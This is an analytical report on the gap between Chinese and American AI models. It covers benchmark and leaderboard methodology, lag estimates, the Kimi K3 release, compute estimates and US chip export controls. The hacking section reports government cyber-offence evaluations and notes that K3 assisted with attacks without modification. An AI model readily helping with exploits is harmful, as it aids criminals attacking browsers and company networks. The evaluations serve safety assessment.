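If the leader gains 14 points a year, a follower 7 points behind has an ordinary lag of six months, because the leader had the follower's current score six months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need 8.4 months to reach the leader's current score. This is the forward lag, and it equals the ordinary lag only when both sides improve at the same pace. The forward lag is the relevant measure for anyone who hopes to use an American lead for safety work, because it is the time the leader can wait before a rival has what it has today. However, it has to be forecast, while the ordinary lag can be calculated from past scores.

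Epoch has since given K3 a score of 157.3, which is still between the scores of the same two OpenAI models, so the first method still gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's trend line for American models passed 157.3 around 10 February, so the trend-line method now gives 5.1 months instead of 6.1. The 90 percent interval for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. That uncertainty alone allows a lag of three to seven months on the same trend line.

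The table applies both methods to the main Chinese models in Epoch's September data. Each lag is the one at the model's release.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Lag from neighbouring US models | Lag from US trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 months | 7.6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5 to 10.4 months | 9.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 to 8.3 months | 8.6 months |
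| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 5.1 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 months | 6.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August update | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 to 8.0 months | 7.9 months |

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap in May and scaling01's estimate of five months in July are compatible because they describe different companies' models, three months apart. In 2026 DeepSeek was further behind than Moonshot. In May Liang estimated that the gap was 12 to 18 months, longer than either CAISI's or Epoch's scores implied for the model he was discussing.

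The estimated gap depends more on the choice of index than on the method. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with neighbouring models, and 2.9 months behind when measured by trend lines. scaling01 considers that index a measure of everyday usefulness because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of it.

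The lag varies even more between individual subjects. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first in a vote on front-end web programming, so it had no lag there. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39 percent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90 percent. According to scaling01, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath.

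The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, also found a large gap in hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

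Epoch calculates separate indexes for some subjects to show such differences. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for mathematics and software, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. With fewer tests, the estimates are less certain. The institutes' overall hacking score for K3 has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on a single benchmark.

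### The gap after Claude Fable 5.2

K3 has the highest Chinese score in Epoch's September table, 157.3. In its newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, nearly 17 points more.

On a benchmark where K3 should score 50 percent, Fable 5.2 should score about 79 percent if the slope is as shallow as WeirdML's and about 97 percent if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's.

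The comparison is unfair to China, however, because the September table predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November. Epoch also refits its scale as new results arrive, so scores from September and November may not be exactly comparable.

American models passed K3's score in March 2026, so even if China had released nothing better since July, the lag at the start of December would be nine months. Dividing the 17-point gap by 14 points a year gives 14 months, which is too long because Fable 5.2 scored well above the trend. Epoch's trend line from September predicted a score of about 168 for the model's release date, with a 90 percent interval from about 164 to 174.

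Chinese models have probably improved since K3. scaling01 found in July that Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that pace, the best Chinese model would now score about 162.5 points, the same as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, and the lag would be about six months. This estimate extrapolates from one company's past progress and will need checking against the newer models' actual scores.

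Fable 5.2 does not change the six-month estimate of the backward lag, which depends on when American models passed the Chinese score, not on how much they have improved since. It does lengthen the forward lag considerably. If Chinese models improve by 13.8 points a year from K3's score in July, they would match Fable 5.2's score of 174 in about October 2027, 11 months after its release.

### What release dates hide

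All these calculations use release dates, but companies have their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American laboratories could add another month to the gap that outsiders see.

A Chinese model that matches an American one's score may also need more computing power to do so. ECI doesn't account for a model's size or how many tokens it uses to reach an answer. K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, reasoned less efficiently than American models, according to scaling01, who therefore thinks the lag measured by ECI is too short. A country whose models need more computing power could run fewer copies of an equally capable model on the same chips.

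Correcting for delays before release requires knowing when both companies finished their models. If OpenAI had also used the American models near K3's score internally for six weeks before release, and Moonshot had announced K3 as soon as it was ready, K3's lag would rise from a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months to a range of about 5.8 to 6.7. If Moonshot had held K3 back for six weeks as well, the delays would cancel out and the lag would not change.

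## Leaderboards, and the case of Kimi K3

Most headlines about who leads in AI come from public leaderboards. Two of the best known are Arena and the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 placed high on both in July 2026, and some commentators concluded that the American lead had gone. On 8 December, no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis' top ten. American companies had released better models since July, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so the July and December results are hard to compare.

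### How Arena turns votes into points

Visitors to Arena vote between two anonymous answers to a request they have typed, and a computer then finds the ratings that best fit the record of which model beat which. The method resembles CAISI's, with a rival model in place of the exam question. Model A's expected share of the votes against model B is:

share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R is a model's rating. Two models with equal ratings each get half the votes. A lead of 39 points gives the higher-rated model 56 percent of the votes, a lead of 174 points 73 percent, and a lead of 400 points 91 percent.

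Small differences in rating are often noise. In early September, 凤凰网 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505, plus or minus 4. Even with nearly 100,000 votes between the two models, the difference was within the margin of error. New models have fewer votes, so their ratings can change a lot. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max entered the ranking in early August at 1,496, 13 points behind the leader, as 凤凰网 reported, but five weeks later its rating had fallen to 1,480.

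Arena scores models on how much visitors like their answers, which is useful to anyone building a chatbot. But a good model from last winter could probably already answer many of the visitors' questions well, and few people will spend an hour checking a proof before they vote. Although Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch's capability scale, in the third week of November it was tied on Arena with Claude Opus 4.6, a model nine months older that came out in February 2026. Both had 1,503 points, according to 凤凰网.

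### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

The most quoted comparison of the two countries comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute. In March 2026 the best American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI put the gap at 2.7 percent and concluded that the difference in performance had "effectively closed".

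The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no useful meaning, because zero on Arena's scale doesn't stand for a model with no ability. The formula uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no vote would change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4 percent.

A lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage, so Stanford HAI was right that voters saw little difference. But the gap had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model and votes between the two would have split almost evenly.

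Expressing rating gaps as percentages also makes large gaps look small. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, enough to win almost three votes in four, but Stanford HAI reports that lead as 15.2 percent.

Stanford HAI has its own doubts about Arena, citing a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that some developers could privately test or swap several versions of a model. A developer who publishes only the best of them benefits from luck as well as skill. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 10 points, the luckiest will score about 8 points too high on average until further votes correct it. Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from Arena improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training on what Arena's visitors prefer.

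### The 6 percent and the 3 percent

Two other percentages that circulated in 2026 came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash.

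Both articles describe a gap in performance, but neither gives a formula for it. ChinaTechNews also mentions the ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark with answers that a computer can check, so Bloomberg Intelligence may be comparing test scores. If so, the percentages at least have a real zero, the score of a model that gets every question wrong.

They would still depend on how hard the test is. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 44 percent behind it on PortBench, the programming test. An average of mostly easy tests will show a small gap, and the gap will shrink as both countries' models approach full marks. Less than three weeks after China Daily's article, Artificial Analysis published a harder version of its index, on which the best Chinese model scored 21 percent below the leader. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the model on which the 3 percent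 headline was based, scored 45 percent below the leader.

The China Daily article contained a hint of this. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities. He thought they were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, which the new index tests heavily.

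### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The Artificial Analysis index is simpler to calculate than a capability scale. The company runs each model on a fixed set of tests, multiplies each result by a weight that people have chosen, and adds up the products:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

The weights w add up to 1, and each score s runs from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in version 5, in four groups that each count for a quarter:

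- **Office work.** AA-Briefcase (15 percent) gives a model tasks from business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files to search. AutomationBench-AA (5 percent) has it operate business software, and breaking a rule brings a zero for the task. GDP.pdf (5 percent) asks questions about long professional documents.
- **Coding.** FrontierCode 2.0 (15 percent) is the private test of changes to open-source projects. Terminal-Bench (10 percent) sets tasks for the command line.
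- **Science.** Terminal-Bench-Science (15 percent) sets 70 research tasks. CritPt (10 percent) has 40 research-level physics problems.
- **General.** AA-Omniscience (15 percent) asks 3,000 factual questions and also rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. HLE-Diamond (10 percent) has 1,000 very hard academic questions.

A model therefore does well if it can finish long tasks alone. The tests are mostly in English, so the index would not measure the advantage Yu thinks Chinese models can have in Chinese.

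AI models do some of the marking. The judges on AA-Briefcase are Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all American, and they could conceivably give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to reduce this bias. Any such bias didn't obviously hurt Kimi K3, which came second on AA-Briefcase in July.

scaling01, whose estimates of the lag appeared in the previous section, objects that people choose the weights and that the index ignores how much information each test gives. In practice the index agrees fairly well with Epoch's scale. scaling01 fitted a curve to models that had both scores and used it to predict K3's place on Epoch's scale from its Artificial Analysis score. The prediction was 158.3, and Epoch's own figure in September was 157.3.

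### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

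K3's best result was first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, where models build web pages and visitors vote on them. It beat every American model on sale, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网 reported that K3 also entered the top ten of Arena's overall ranking in its first week. Building attractive web pages is valuable work, but voters judge mainly what they can see and click, so the front-end result is weaker evidence that K3 can maintain a large program.

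K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. At the time, only about a fifth of the index came from private tests, so a developer could have prepared for most of it. K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, with 1,547 points to Fable 5's 1,583. That result is stronger evidence, because the test was private and not yet part of the index.

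K3 was one of several models to approach the leader that month. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies, Moonshot among them, with a model above 50 points on its index, up from two in early June. Three of the four newcomers had arrived since 8 July, including two American companies, xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and Meta.

Moonshot also published its own results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 12 tests of agents, 12 of vision, 8 of coding and 3 of reasoning and knowledge. The list had no tests of long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, none that measured how many tokens a model needs, and hardly any serious mathematics. K3 would probably have won a smaller share if these had been included. A count of wins also treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of thirty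 points.

K3 failed to beat Fable 5 on 23 of 35 tests, even though Moonshot had chosen the tests. scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable with the American frontier in coding, though not overall. A narrower test, KernelBench, supports that view. It measures whether a model can write fast low-level programs for AI chips, and K3 and Fable 5 were both at the frontier. Researchers use such programs to run their experiments, so this skill helps a laboratory build its next model.

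The Arena results supported the claim that a Chinese model had matched or beaten the best commercially available American models at building web pages and was close to them in general chat. Epoch's scale still put K3 about five months behind. Axios made a broader claim, opening its article with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It added that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

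K3 lost first place in front-end coding to Claude Opus 5 within about ten days. By 2 August Opus 5 had 1,705 points in that ranking and K3 had 1,676, which means voters would choose Opus 5 over K3 about 54 percent of the time. On 6 August Opus 5 also led the Artificial Analysis (2026) index with 63 points.

### Hacking and mathematics

The strongest evidence that K3 had not caught up comes from the joint test by the British and American AI institutes, which measured an ability Moonshot had left off its list. It was the first time Britain's AI Security Institute had published a separate assessment of a Chinese model.

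One of the tests, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses the 41 Chrome flaws described in the previous section and gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, while K3 scored 32.2 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent.

The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete their simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. K3 evidently has the skills to complete the attack but can't use them reliably. The simulation had no defenders, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-guarded company.

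K3 did badly in mathematics too. The table sets these results beside its successes in July.

| Test | What earns points | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Web pages that visitors prefer | First | Below K3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | A weighted mix, mostly agent tasks and coding | 57 | 60 |
| AA-Briefcase | Reports and files for long business projects | 1,547 | 1,583 |
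| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack on a browser | 32% | 76% (average) |
| Simulated network attack | Steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Correct answers to expert-level mathematics problems | About 39% | Close to 90% |

K3 came close to the American models on work that many customers pay for, but it was far behind on problems that require long chains of exact reasoning. Moonshot may have concentrated on what sells. The Decoder suggests another explanation, that K3 learned from the outputs of American models, which refuse most requests for help with hacking.

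Because the American models ran without their safeguards, the scores compare what the models can do. K3 helped with attacks without modification, so a criminal choosing between the public versions might well get more help from K3.

According to The Decoder, the gap of 44 percentage points on ExploitBench fits the British institute's wider estimate that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. A gap that large can represent only months of progress because scores on some benchmarks climb very quickly. If ExploitBench's slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, the difference between 32 and 76 percent would be about 9 points on Epoch's scale, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent American pace. With a shallower slope, the lag would be much longer, and nobody has published ExploitBench's slope.

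### The rankings in December

Chinese companies released two more large models at the start of December: Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and, on 3 December, MiniMax M4. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while its predecessor M3 scored 19 on the same version of the index. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) quotes Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, as saying that M4.1 is already in development. Lee wouldn't promise that M4.1 would beat Claude Opus 5.5, but he expected it to come closer.

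These models did not get China back into the top ten. 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary of 8 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten places and that a model needed 51 points to join them. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 62. M4 was 12th, K3.1 Pro 13th, Qwen4-Max 15th, GLM-5.4 16th and StepFun's Step 5 17th.

Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *MiniMax-M4*, confirms the score of 47. The page also ranks M4 41st out of 99. This isn't directly comparable with 12th place, because the ranking covers only models in the same price class and probably counts different effort settings of one model as separate entries.

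In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, still Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. The gap was 39 points, the same as in March, although both countries had new leaders. K3's rating had hardly changed since early August, when it was 13th with 1,485. It fell nine places because other companies released models that voters liked slightly more. Dozens of models have ratings this close, so a model can quickly drop in rank while the gap in points barely changes.

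Chinese models did worse in front-end coding, where K3 had caused such excitement. By mid-November the best of them was K3.1 Pro, in 12th place, according to 凤凰网. In the same week's ranking of video generators, models from ByteDance and Alibaba were sixth, seventh and eighth.

### From 4 points to 18

The 虎嗅 commentary also says that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind in December, compared with 4 in January. Both figures are correct, but they come from different versions of the index.

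| Date in 2026 | Version | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2: 51 | Kimi K2.5: 47 | 4 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| 8 December | 5.0.2 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | MiniMax M4: 47 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. Version 4.1, in June, brought harder tasks for agents, version 4.2 dropped a science test that had become too easy, and version 5 added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. The same model, MiniMax M3, scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' version 4.1 (2026) and now scores 19 on Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* page.

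The announcement of version 5 lets us separate the effect of the new tests from that of new models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3, the last of the old series, and 12 points behind on version 5. The gap has grown by 14 points since January, and 9 of those points appeared when Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

The gap then grew by another 6 points in six weeks. Better American models raised the highest American score by 7 points, while the highest Chinese score rose by 1. Even that one point may not be progress, because K3.1 Pro's score also went from 46 to 47, apparently when Artificial Analysis updated one of the tests.

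The 9 points are not a mere quirk of the scale, though. Harder tests can reveal a difference that easier ones hid. Since version 5 also raised the share of private tests to 60 percent, 虎嗅 suggests that it exposed models whose developers had trained for the old questions. Comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with K3.1 Pro shows where the 12 points came from:

| Test | Weight | Private? | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
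|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 46% | 25% | 3.2 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | 50% | Mixed | | | Close to zero |

K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score dates from December and the others from October. Four tests account for nearly the whole gap, and two that are not private account for more than half of it. Most of HLE-Diamond's questions had been public for well over a year, so developers could have trained on them, but K3.1 Pro still scored only a little more than half as much as Opus 5.5. This suggests that the new tests widened the gap mainly because they are harder, and less because developers had prepared for the old ones. On the other half of the index, which includes office work, factual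 questions and command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro was about level with Opus 5.5 overall.

In July, scaling01 had extended the trends on the old index and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. scaling01 doubted that forecast, and the new version of the index gives good reason for the doubt. As models approach the top of an easy scale, the leader has less room to improve, so a follower seems to be catching up even if it isn't.

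Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* page plots the index by country and describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, the method that CAISI and Epoch use. The Progress Index is better than the main index for judging whether the gap has grown since January.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute that Yu used to run, found much the same order in results it published on 9 December for more than 30 models and agents. Claude Fable 5.2 came first, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and MiniMax M4, in tenth place, was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to IT之家's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026). The academy also rated M4 about level with Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. It has no obvious reason to favour American companies,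 so its ranking is a useful check on Artificial Analysis.

The academy also tested the same models with different agent frameworks, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. Switching frameworks changed a model's score by up to 14.5 points. Artificial Analysis runs many of its agent tests in its own framework, so a model that works best with its developer's software may do worse in those tests than it would for customers who use that software.

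## Computing power, chips and money

China's shortage of computing power is more serious than the months-long gap between Chinese and American models suggests. American companies have more and better AI chips. Published estimates of the American advantage range from about twofold to more than 36-fold, depending on whether the comparison is between countries, data centres or companies.

A laboratory must divide its chips among training, experiments and inference (running finished models and agents for customers and staff). A company short of chips can still train one good model by putting everything else aside, but it will have tested fewer ideas beforehand and may have to turn customers away afterwards.

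### How much computing a model takes to train

The usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

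6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10²⁴. For xAI's Grok 3, released two months after V3, it estimates about 3.5 × 10²⁶, or 100 times as much. American companies seldom publish the numbers required for the formula, so Epoch often relies on indirect evidence. It labels three of the estimates in this table speculative. The ECI scores date from December 2025 and have changed slightly since.

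| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open model) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
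| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Training compute only loosely predicts capability. R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth as much.

Few comparable figures exist for the models of 2026, but a rough estimate is possible for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which uses 71 billion parameters per token. Epoch's computing figure for Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion, implies 36 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on the same amount of text, pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a twentieth of the total for Grok 3, which came out almost two years earlier. A model with 800 billion active parameters, the size Liang attributes to the largest American one, would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations with the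 same text. Both estimates are probably too low, because developers now train on more text and use a good deal of computing for reinforcement learning.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

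Cottier and Bye worked this out mainly from the cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling limits how much power the computers in a building can draw. They identified the type, size and number of the cooling units in satellite images and calculated that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They left out a northern group of nearly identical buildings, which have few cooling towers and probably hold ordinary servers. Blurred fans and water vapour above the towers suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

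They then used estimates of Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips the site had installed, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an Nvidia H100, so Horinger would have roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the upper figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

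According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was one of Google's, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Horinger site in China reached that size two years later, by which time the size of the world's largest data centre had been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to the size of Colossus 2.

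CSIS's think-tank study *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need parity with the United States, only enough chips to match the leading training runs. Horinger's chips can do at most 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, they could do the arithmetic for Grok 3 in about nine weeks. With 16-bit numbers, which chips process about half as fast, Grok 3 would take four months and DeepSeek-V3 little more than a day. Huawei would have to turn away every other customer to train a model this way, and keeping 100,000 chips working together is hard. CSIS also expects that by 2030 training a single frontier model will take millions of chips, far more than a site like Horinger could provide.

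### How much each country has

The best current estimate of national totals is in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and domestic production data. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is about seven times China's. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives roughly the same ratio, although he may be relying on the same data.

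Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world's total computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's country shares would put about 12 million of these in the United States and 1.7 million in China. Epoch's separate research on smuggling implies a similar figure for China, about 2 million at the end of 2025.

An older method adds up the clusters that researchers can identify. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data in February and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds, because they included only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which ignores memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. The software for Huawei's chips is weak, so the chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest.

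Counting chips by location also misses the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing makes up a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary. If so, Chinese companies can use about 13 percent of the world total, and the ratio falls to between 5 and 6 to 1.

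China comes closer to the United States in electricity for data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. These figures cover all computing, not only AI, and the paper notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

The gap between individual companies is much wider. 虎嗅 cites a forecast by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times as much computing power as ByteDance's research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. The forecast implies that DeepSeek would have up to 50,000 B300-equivalents, or about 125,000 H100-equivalents, roughly six times what Liang said the company had in May. DeepSeek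 has since raised billions of dollars to buy chips, so this is possible, but it would have to get them very quickly.

China's chips are split among more companies than America's, as Liang complains, but American laboratories don't get all of their country's chips either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share, so their advantage over DeepSeek could grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stays the same.

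### What the United States lets China buy and rent

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Washington's policy was to refuse nearly all licence applications until December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Officials now decide case by case. They have approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*.

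The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation and calculates about as fast as an H100. A B300, from the current generation, is about two and a half times as fast. But the older generation is still useful for frontier work. In December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

If all the approved chips were H200s and reached their buyers, they would add about 900,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 2 million China had at the end of 2025. But some approved chips may not be delivered. According to the Institute for Progress, applicants have to certify that the sale won't reduce the supply to American customers. Beijing may also discourage purchases, as it did with the H20.

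Chinese companies have also been renting chips abroad. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, which together have nearly half the computing power of Horinger. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year contracts there. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that such arrangements were legal.

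In November the US Commerce Department moved against them. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs the export controls, announced a new rule on 15 November, in a press release that follows Trump's order on terminology and speaks of "super intelligence (SI) chips". The rule took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its two main requirements for data centres:

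- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the building is.
- They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which US officials regard as diversion risks. Customers with American headquarters are exempt but must be reported.

The rule controls shipments of chips but not renting, so a data centre that already has its chips can probably go on serving Chinese customers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license renting too. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, but at the start of December it was still before the Senate.

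Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate relies largely on indictments and press reports and is somewhat higher than others. It covers only chips that physically enter China, so it doesn't overlap with the rented ones.

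Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. American prosecutors are investigating whether chips that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, ended up in China. Megaspeed had handled at least $7.5 billion of these chips.

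### Chips made in China

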